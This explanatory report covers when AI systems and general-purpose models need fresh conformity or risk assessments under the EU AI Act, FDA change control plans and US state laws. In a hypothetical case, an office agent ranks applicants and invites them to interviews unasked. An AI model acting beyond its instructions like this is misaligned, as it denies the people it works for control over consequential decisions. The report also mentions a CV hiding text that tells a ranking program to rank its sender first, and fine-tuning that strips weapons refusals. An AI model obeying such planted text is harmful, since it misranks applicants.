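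The preamble describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A provider whose engineers retrain the program by hand every three months therefore probably can't use Article 43(4). It may not need to, because the general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. Either way, the provider may have to show an authority that it planned the change, so it should document manual retraining as carefully as automatic learning.

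### The incentive to plan broadly

If a provider retrained its program every month and each retraining counted as a substantial change, verification alone could cost €36,000–90,000 a year at the Commission's 2021 estimates. The right paragraph in the first assessment avoids this cost, and the more it covers, the more it saves. The example wordings below are invented.

| What the provider writes | What it might later claim to have planned |
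|---|---|
| "We will retrain the model on the latest 12 months of applications for entry-level retail jobs, and release it only if it passes the original tests." | That retraining |
| "We will retrain the model on new recruitment data." | Retraining for other jobs or other countries |
| "We will improve the program over time." | Almost any change |

A promise to "improve the program" should not qualify, because nobody can assess an improvement the provider has not specified. A plan to use "new recruitment data" is harder to judge. Annex IV of the Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of how the provider will keep the system compliant, but does not define "detailed". If the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, no outsider has to approve the wording before launch.

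Schnurr calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice because it affects who bears the burden of later ones. A broad plan is reasonable if the vendor has tested the whole range the plan describes, such as every cut-off score customers may choose.

### The FDA's change control plan

In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs new authorisation from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the agency authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without another submission.

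The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It recommends the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 edition, which explains them in detail:

1. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often the maker expects to update the device, whether the updates are automatic, and whether every hospital gets the same version. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.
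2. The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker sets the pass marks in advance. If a version fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release that version.
3. The *impact assessment* compares the device after each change with the unmodified device and weighs the benefits and risks, including bias. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

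The planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. The AI Act has no such explicit limit, and its definition of a substantial modification, read literally, would exempt even a planned change of purpose. The table gives some of the FDA's hypothetical examples of changes that advance clearance would and would not cover.

| Device | Within the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion analysis | Running on two more smartphones with suitable cameras | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering a version directly to patients |
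| Intensive-care monitor | Reducing false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | Claiming to predict a crisis before it begins |
| Feeding-tube check on X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs on the same images |
| Ventilator advice | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, by the agreed method | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

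The ventilator's maker loses the exemption even though it planned the change, because it did not follow the agreed method. In the monitor example, the planned retraining gives the model an unexpected ability to predict crises. The maker must file a new submission before it can advertise that ability, because the plan has no method for testing it.

A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can take legal action, including seizing the device. A maker may skip a planned change, but rewriting the plan usually requires a new submission. The FDA also suggests that makers consider whether to test an update together with other equipment that uses the device's output. Considering this could have exposed the problem in Schnurr's hospital, where a planned update to one vendor's risk score delayed another vendor's ward alarm.

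A separate FDA draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, proposes a policy on these plans for medical devices in general, not only those that use AI.

### An update under a real plan

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. The original version used only CT scans. Version 2 adds a second AI model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the program uses the original model.

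*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (patients with the disease whom the program detects) | 41.0%, or 34 of 83 | 44.6%, or 37 of 83 |
| Specificity (patients without the disease whom the program clears) | 86.6%, or 188 of 217 | 88.0%, or 191 of 217 |

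The improvement is small enough to be due to chance, but the plan did not require one. Version 2 had to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The test also had to rule out, with reasonable confidence, a drop of more than ten percentage points in either figure, and it did.

The researchers, some of whom work for Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, reused the patients from the original study. That makes the comparison between versions fair, but it doesn't independently test how well either version works elsewhere. The case also shows that a planned change can be large, since IMVARIA added a new type of AI model and three new inputs without a new submission.

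### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked for these plans among 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 43 (5.4%), according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. A list of changes was publicly reported for 90% of these plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. The FDA may have received more information than was made public.

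*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. Radiology accounted for 15 of the 28. The two studies probably counted devices differently, since the other study's 794 devices over three years average about 265 a year, compared with 168 here.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. One barrier may be that a maker has to know before launch what it will want to change and how it will test the result. Some makers may also have no major changes in mind, so a plan would be wasted work for them.

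### The EU's approach to medical software

Schnurr recommends the EU guidance on medical device software as a model. It sorts changes by type, with examples and a flowchart. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the member states' authorities, revised the guidance in 2023.

The guidance applies to devices with certificates under the EU's older medical device laws. Makers can keep selling these devices for a transitional period if they do not change them significantly. The guidance is therefore closer to the AI Act's rule on systems sold before the high-risk requirements apply than to Article 43(4).

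With a flowchart, the maker doesn't have to predict its updates years ahead, but only a test can show whether a particular retraining did harm. An FDA-style plan specifies that test in advance. A company that sells in both the US and the EU could reuse much of its FDA plan as documentation under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, although the FDA's approval would not bind a European assessor.

### How five small losses add up

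Suppose a program that detects bleeding in the brain starts with a sensitivity of 92%. Its plan allows each update to lower sensitivity by up to one percentage point from the previous version, and each update lowers it by the full point.

| Version | Sensitivity | Against the previous version | Against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 91% | −1 | −1 |
| Update 2 | 90% | −1 | −2 |
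| Update 3 | 89% | −1 | −3 |
| Update 4 | 88% | −1 | −4 |
| Update 5 | 87% | −1 | −5 |

All five updates pass. Among 1,000 patients with bleeding, the original version misses 80 and update 5 misses 130, an increase of more than 60%. If the plan had measured the one-point limit from the original version, update 2 would have failed.

Comparing a changed system with the original also makes a decline easier to detect. If the test set contains 400 patients with bleeding, a loss of one percentage point means four more missed patients, which could easily be chance. A loss of five points means 20 more, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

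Small test sets often force a provider to accept wide margins. Fibresolve's had only 83 patients with the disease, so one more missed patient would have lowered its sensitivity by 1.2 points, enough to exceed a one-point margin. But if each update is allowed a ten-point drop from the previous version, two updates could in principle lower sensitivity by 20 points. This problem could not arise with IMVARIA's first update, because version 1 was both the original and the previous version.

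### Choosing the baseline

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. Testing against the original alone can miss a decline between versions. If an early update raises the bleeding detector's sensitivity to 95% and a later one lowers it to 91.5%, the latest version is only half a point below the original, but doctors who have come to rely on the better version would notice the 3.5-point drop.

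The provider also needs to know whether a drop in the detection rate comes from the updates or from a change in the patients or their scans. Suppose update 5 detects 87% of cases on this year's scans. If the original version also detects 87% of them, the scans have probably changed, perhaps because the hospital bought new scanners. If the original detects 92%, the updates caused the drop. The provider has to keep a working copy of the original to make this comparison, because the stored result from the first assessment covers only the older scans.

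A practical baseline could work as follows:

1. Before launch, the provider sets a maximum loss against the original, a maximum loss against the latest version, and a minimum that applies whatever the cause of a decline.
2. It runs all the versions it compares on the same recent cases.
3. It keeps those cases away from the developers and regularly adds new ones. Otherwise, the developers can gradually learn what passes the test.
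4. It replaces the original as the baseline only after a new full assessment.

US law has a similar rule for makers seeking clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. If the FDA later clears an updated version through a new submission, makers can use that version for the comparison. The baseline can therefore still fall from one clearance to the next, which is a good reason to set a fixed minimum as well.

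Fixed limits would also catch some accumulated changes under the AI Act. Suppose the applicant-ranking program starts with a one-point difference between applicants with and without an employment gap, and each update adds half a point. The third update brings the difference to 2.5 points, above the provider's two-point limit. But providers choose many of these limits themselves. If the maker of the bleeding detector had promised only "at least 85%", all five updates would have passed.

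### Why the average is not enough

Even a comparison with the original can miss serious harm if it uses only average performance. In this invented example, an update makes the bleeding detector slightly better for most patients but much worse for the oldest.

| Patients with bleeding | Share of the total | Original sensitivity | Sensitivity after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 90% | 92% | 94% |
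| 80 and over | 10% | 92% | 74% |
| **All** | **100%** | **92%** | **92%** |

The average has not moved, but the program now misses 26 of every 100 older patients instead of 8.

Fibresolve's detection rate also varies widely between groups of patients. The update left the rate at 11.8% for patients with the disease whose lung capacity was above 75% of the expected value, although version 2 detected 44.6% of patients with the disease overall. A doctor who knew only the overall rate would trust a negative result too much for someone with mild disease.

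The FDA suggests that makers identify high-risk groups in advance and consider collecting extra data on specific groups. Makers often need that extra data. With only 100 older patients in the test set, for example, chance alone could move the measured sensitivity by about five points in either direction, so the test couldn't reliably show whether a one-point limit for that group had been met.

Testing every conceivable group, however, makes false alarms likely. If a harmless update has a 5% chance of wrongly failing in each of 20 groups, and the results are independent, it has a 64% chance of failing in at least one. The provider should therefore choose a few groups before testing, based on who could be seriously harmed, and repeat a surprising result on new data before acting on it.

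### Is a periodic review worth its cost?

Schnurr suggests that the Commission could require a periodic check of whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. Schnurr presents this as a safeguard in case the rules for individual updates prove too lenient, but warns that it would add to companies' compliance burden.

The burden depends on what the check involves. Suppose a provider of the applicant-ranking program can compare the current version with the original and read the change log for €2,000, while a full analysis costs €12,000. If the short review would avert as much of the loss as the full analysis, it is worth its cost when the chance of a serious defect exceeds 0.17%, compared with the 1% calculated earlier for the full analysis. These figures are invented, but they support doing a short review first and a full analysis only if the review finds a problem.

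Comparing every update with the original works better than an annual review for anything a test can measure, because a loss that began in February might go unnoticed until a review in December. The review is more useful for changes that tests do not measure. For example, a retailer might extend the applicant-ranking program from cashiers to shelf stackers, then to warehouse staff, shift supervisors and store managers. No single step looks like a new purpose, but the vendor never assessed the program for choosing managers.

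The review could take place after a set number of updates instead of once a year. This would spare providers that rarely change anything, but a provider could then postpone the review by combining several updates into one. A fixed date is harder to avoid, and a provider that has changed nothing could simply confirm that. EU railway companies already have to consider earlier changes whenever they judge a new one.

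The AI Act defines a substantial modification as "a change", so the retailer could argue that four small steps are not one change. An authority could reply that the definition refers back to the initial conformity assessment, which Ferrario also treats as the baseline for later comparisons. The authority would then compare store managers with the entry-level jobs that the vendor assessed, rather than with the shift supervisors the retailer had added last.

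## What triggers a full analysis of a general-purpose model?

The vendor of the applicant-ranking program had to name its purpose before the first sale, so an authority can compare later changes with that purpose. The maker of a *general-purpose AI model* has no single purpose to name, because the model can perform many tasks and other companies build it into many products. It might draft emails for one customer, write software for another and answer a stranger's questions about viruses. Under EU law, whether such a model needs a full analysis therefore depends mainly on how capable it is, and the amount of computation used to train it serves as a first sign of capability.

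### Why a list of uses is not enough

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. The office assistant that recruiters paste CVs into is a system, and its answers are written by a language model that often comes from a different company. The list of high-risk uses applies only to systems.

Schnurr notes that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed purpose to compare a new use with. In one of Schnurr's examples, university lecturers use a general-purpose assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the students' answers by hand. Evaluating learning outcomes is a listed use, and a wrong sample solution could lower students' marks, but the university did not intend AI to grade students. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many customers like this university into providers of high-risk systems.

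The list also leaves out some of the gravest dangers. A model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus matches no entry in Annex III, because nobody sells it for that purpose. Analyzing the model itself can cover this danger before anyone decides what to build with it.

### The EU's threshold

The Act requires a full risk analysis for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities", can spread at scale through the products built on them, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

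High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this level is not fixed and will change as models improve. A model enters the class in one of two ways:

- It has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.
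- The Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs and reserve the computers in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the main run starts. A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must keep fulfilling its duties while the Commission considers the argument.

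*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that being among the most advanced models should not be enough to trigger a full analysis, since a model with near-perfect safeguards might pose no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class. The Commission's rule is safer because the analysis is meant to test how good those safeguards are.

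The duties have applied since August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Estimating the computation

For many large language models, the Commission accepts this approximation:

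training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text that the model learns from. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 10% below the threshold. However, one trillion of those tokens came from an earlier model of the same size, which wrote 10 trillion tokens of practice text for the company. The company kept the best tenth and published none of it. The guidelines count the computation behind all such private text, including the discarded part. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so the practice text adds

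2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the company must notify the Commission.

The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a company this close to the threshold could honestly estimate that it is on either side. The company could also have brought the total back down to 9 × 10²⁴ for the same model by publishing all its practice text, because it would not then have had to count the computation used to generate that text.

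### When the Code requires a full assessment

The Act requires providers in this class to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives few details. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies them in its chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it must demonstrate compliance another way.

In a full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. Every provider must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The Code requires this process:

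1. before the provider places the model on the market;
2. when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks;
3. at least every six months, if the model is among the provider's most capable on the market.

The six-month rule does not apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. In every case, the provider can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

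Samwald and colleagues give five examples of grounds for the second condition:

- A circumstance has arisen that the provider had listed in advance as one that would invalidate its justification.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computation at use.
- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
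- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments, such as much better test methods, suggest that the old assessment is materially inaccurate.

Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests, which can be automated. It chooses the trigger points for these tests and must justify them in its safety framework. It can define them by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, computation used to run the model, or what the model has the means to do. Depending on the test results, monitoring and any incidents, the provider then widens the assessment or carries out a full one.

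The next table applies these rules to the invented model.

| Event | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Training passes a checkpoint that the provider chose as a trigger point | Lighter tests |
| The provider is about to launch the model | Full assessment first |
| The provider lets the model browse the web and send emails | If material, full assessment before customers get the tools |
| The provider lets the model reason for an hour instead of a minute | If material, full assessment before customers get the longer limit |
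| Hundreds of hospitals start asking the model for treatment advice | If material, full assessment within a reasonable time after the provider learns of it |

The last deadline is looser because a provider controls its own changes but may learn of its customers' changes only afterwards.

Whether a full analysis is required depends largely on the word "material", which the provider interprets first. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks. Their tests have largely focused on the standard public release, with less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which open a model to selected users on special terms. Removing a filter on virology questions for vetted laboratories changes the model's answers without changing its parameters, so a careful provider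 would reassess the risks before the programme opens.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

If the original provider keeps training its model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the Code's rules on updates apply. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training computation.

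One third of the invented model's original training computation is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that typical fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset) uses less than 1% of the original computation. For this model, that would be at most 1.1 × 10²³ operations, so a modifier would have to use more than thirty times as much to become the provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

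If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. If the modification uses more than that, the modified version also counts as a model with systemic risk, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and do its own assessment.

The one-third rule measures the computation used to change a model, which is a poor guide to the change's effect. A company might use far less than 1% of the original computation to train a model to stop refusing questions about weapons. Only the original provider then has a duty to analyse the modified model, and it may never hear of that model if it let anyone download the original.

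Some modifications involve no training. Hacker and Holweg rank the techniques from detailed prompts and changed settings, through giving the model a company's documents to consult, to fine-tuning and *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The techniques at the low end never count towards the one-third threshold, however much they change the answers. Hacker and Holweg's combined test also looks for new or increased risks, so it would catch the missing refusals, but every modifier would have to do a small analysis to find out whether it must do a full one.

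### State laws and company policies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so the invented model would fall under the EU rules but not California's. Developers of covered models with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must summarise their assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model, but the law does not define how large a modification has to be. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

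Under the revenue condition, a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold little does not need to do a full analysis, although it must still publish basic information about its models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had advised against generic thresholds based on the developer rather than the model.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it close to California's law. The version the legislature first passed would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Thresholds that count only a model's own training can miss such models.

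In their own policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and release controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Companies have to test a model to know whether it has reached a threshold, so they also need a rule for when to test. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their policies.

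Effective compute adjusts the raw count of training computation for better methods. If a new training method is twice as efficient, the same computation counts double. Effective compute therefore tracks capability better than the raw count used in the EU and state laws, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

| | Models covered | When an assessment or report is due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designated | Before release, after material changes, and usually every six months for the most capable | In force, but the Code is voluntary |
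| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | On release of a new or substantially modified model | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Company policies | The company's own most capable models | When the company's own rule calls for tests | Voluntary, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework |

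A company can cover several of these rules in one document. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework that draws mainly on the EU Code and also on SB 53.

### Three proposals in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article by the news site Transformer, members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

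- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Under SB 53, the developer assesses its own model and publishes a summary. The MONITOR Act would make release depend on the government's judgement instead. The SAFE AI Act could let evaluators see a problem while the company is still developing the model, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

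### Is computation a good criterion?

A company can calculate a model's training computation before the model exists, but it can test the model's capabilities only after training has produced a version to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring computation, and that data centre operators may be able to verify a developer's figure.

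The main objection to fixed compute thresholds is that a model's capability depends on much more than compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Recent models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show how fast efficiency improves. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion parameters for each token, outperforms the older V3.2, which uses 37 billion, on a wide range of tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash uses at most 16 billion and matches the larger V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion. If DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash and V4-Pro on the same amount of text, V4.1-Flash needed about a third of the computation.

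Efficiency improves more for some skills than for others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance that developers achieve with a given amount of initial training. That performance soon levelled off on some tasks but kept rising in mathematics. A threshold that still works for one kind of risk may therefore be out of date for another.

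Models can also gain abilities after training, for example by reasoning for longer before they answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold law bases a duty on the computation used to run a model. The EU Code treats this computation as a possible reason for reassessment, but only for models already in the class. If the invented company had published its practice text, its model would have stayed below the threshold even if it reasoned for an hour per question.

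#### Too many models and too few

The threshold also covers models that are no longer exceptional. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the Code's chairs say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and suggest raising the threshold, adding capability criteria, or giving providers a fast way to contest the presumption.

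France and Germany also pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the year's priorities. But Bertuzzi reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), that the Commission had not committed to an update, and *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force in September.

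Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would exempt many ordinary models from a full analysis, but it would also exempt more of the efficient ones. This problem is easy to overlook because the Act's definition compares each model with the most advanced ones. A model that matched the best in 2024 may no longer count as highly capable in 2026, but if it could help someone make a pathogen in 2024, it probably still can. A company may also be able to build an equally capable model far more cheaply by now.

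#### The first-filter reply

Defenders of the threshold can accept most of these objections. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that computation should not be the only criterion and may work best as an easily applied first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some researchers support computation thresholds if regulators design them well, some reject them, and some would combine them with measures more closely tied to risk.

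The reply works well for false alarms, because a provider whose model is unremarkable can present its test results and ask for the model to be removed from the class. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold. The filter misses those, so finding them takes a second method, which in the EU is designation.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, even though its training took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, but its guidelines exclude models that perform only a narrow set of tasks.

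The Commission must also find out about such a model, since providers have no duty to report models below the threshold. LexisNexis reports that the Commission lowered the priority of its work on the criteria for systemic risk in 2026. The filter would be easier to defend if developers of models between, say, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations had to run a short set of standard tests and report the results. Developers with worrying results would then need to do a full assessment, and the others would avoid most of the cost.

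### Agents that take on high-risk tasks unasked

A model below every threshold can still do high-risk work if it powers an AI agent. Schnurr describes a general-purpose agent connected to a whole organisation's information systems. The agent may contribute to a listed purpose even though nobody deployed it for that.

Suppose the logistics company gives its office assistant access to email, calendars and personnel files. A manager writes, "Get the warehouse vacancy filled by Friday." The agent opens the applications, ranks the applicants without being told to, and invites five of them to interviews.

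If the seller consistently excluded hiring from the assistant's uses, it probably does not have to do a full analysis. Article 25 could make the employer the provider if it changed the assistant's purpose, but the employer could argue that it only set a goal. That argument is weak here because filling a vacancy obviously involves choosing between applicants. It would be stronger if the manager had asked the agent to reduce overtime and the agent had started scoring workers' performance and moving their shifts.

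The provider of the underlying model might have had to do a full assessment before it offered access to email and files. But that assessment concerns systemic risks such as cyberattacks, and one unfair choice of applicants is not a systemic risk. The rules for models therefore cover the agent's new tools but probably not its use in hiring. The rules for systems cover that use only if someone intended the agent for it.

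One remedy would be to base the trigger on permissions. Before connecting an agent, a company would list what the agent can read and do. An agent that can open job applications and send interview invitations can select applicants, whatever purpose its instructions state. Taken literally, this rule would make almost every office agent high-risk, because even an agent with only an email account could ask a colleague for the applicants' CVs.

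A narrower rule would apply when the agent reaches a listed task. The software would stop the agent before it evaluated an applicant or an employee, hand the task to a person and record the event. If the log contained twenty such events in a month, the company could no longer claim that the use was accidental and would have to block the task or get a full analysis done. The rule's weakness is that the software may not recognise a listed task. An agent that "sorts the files by fit" may be ranking people without using any word that the software looks for. Blocking the agent's access to the applications folder is more reliable but makes the assistant less useful.

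## Can test results or incidents trigger a full analysis?

A rule based on an agent's permissions applies before anyone knows how the agent behaves. Tests and incidents show how it behaves, but under EU law they rarely determine on their own whether a full analysis is required. A bad test result seldom puts a system in the high-risk class, though a good one can reduce the analysis that a general-purpose model needs. If a serious incident occurs after release, the provider must investigate it and reassess the risk.

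### Faults, changed conditions and attacks

Article 15 of the AI Act has separate requirements for robustness and cybersecurity, both meant to keep a high-risk system performing consistently. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that robustness concerns unintentional causes of inconsistent performance, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones. The table gives invented examples for the applicant-ranking program.

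| Problem | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | The program misreads dates in scanned CVs and finds employment gaps that don't exist | Robustness |
| Changed conditions | After mass layoffs, many more good applicants have gaps than in the training data | Robustness |
| Deliberate attack | An applicant hides white text in a CV that tells the program to rank them first | Cybersecurity |

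Researchers call a change in the incoming data a *distribution shift*. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a new X-ray machine. A system can also cause a shift itself. If applicants learn that the program penalises gaps in their CVs, they will start to disguise those gaps, and the CVs will no longer resemble the program's training data.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against faults, but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest the standards differ because a provider controls most causes of ordinary faults but can't control attackers.

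Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing a system's results on normal data with its results on altered data. How robust the system looks depends on the measure they use. Suppose a program screens 1,000 job applicants, 100 of whom are qualified. With clean CVs, it finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly accepts 20 of the other 900, so it is right about 97% of all applicants. With badly scanned CVs, it finds only 60 of the 100 and still wrongly accepts 20, so it is right about 94%. Overall accuracy falls by only three percentage points, which makes the program look robust, but the share of qualified applicants it finds falls by thirty. The Act leaves the choice of measure to providers, so Nolte and colleagues want technical standards to tell them how to choose.

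They also found no robustness requirement for general-purpose models, even those with systemic risk, which need only meet a cybersecurity requirement. The company that makes the language model inside the applicant-ranking program therefore has no explicit duty to make sure it can cope with bad scans, although the program's provider does.

### Why an unreliable system can stay outside the high-risk class

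How often a system fails has little effect on its classification, so a meeting-room scheduler that double-books every tenth meeting needs no full analysis. A test can change the classification if it reveals a danger that nobody had considered. For example, the maker of the heating scheduler might find that, after a power cut, the program can keep the boiler at full heat until the tap water scalds someone. The scheduler would then be a safety component, and it would be high-risk if the law also requires an outside assessment of the boiler.

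If test results give a provider reason to think that a system already classed as high-risk breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires the provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. If retraining caused the problem, the results may also show that the retraining was a substantial modification.

### Less analysis for a model that is "similarly safe or safer"

High accuracy can't exempt a recruitment program from the analysis. Good results count for more under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which lets a provider do less analysis if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The provider compares the models separately for each systemic risk, so a new model may qualify for less analysis of biological weapons risk but not of cyberattack risk.

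The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with acceptable risks and the AI Office has received the provider's report on it.
2. The provider knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and means of acting. The Code assumes this for models that the provider developed itself.
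3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

1. The provider does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. These can be light tests but must be at least state of the art. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
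3. No known difference between the models could foreseeably increase the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that it is higher.

The provider must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. If the model qualifies, the provider does not have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk, and the Code relaxes the duty to repeat the full assessment every six months. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or complete the parts it skipped.

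For example, a company has fully assessed a large model and now wants to sell a smaller one. The small model scores 58% on a virology benchmark, against 64% for the large one, so it could qualify on biological risk. It scores 49% on a hacking benchmark, against 44% for the large one, so it probably doesn't qualify on cyberattacks unless the company can show that the five extra points make no material difference.

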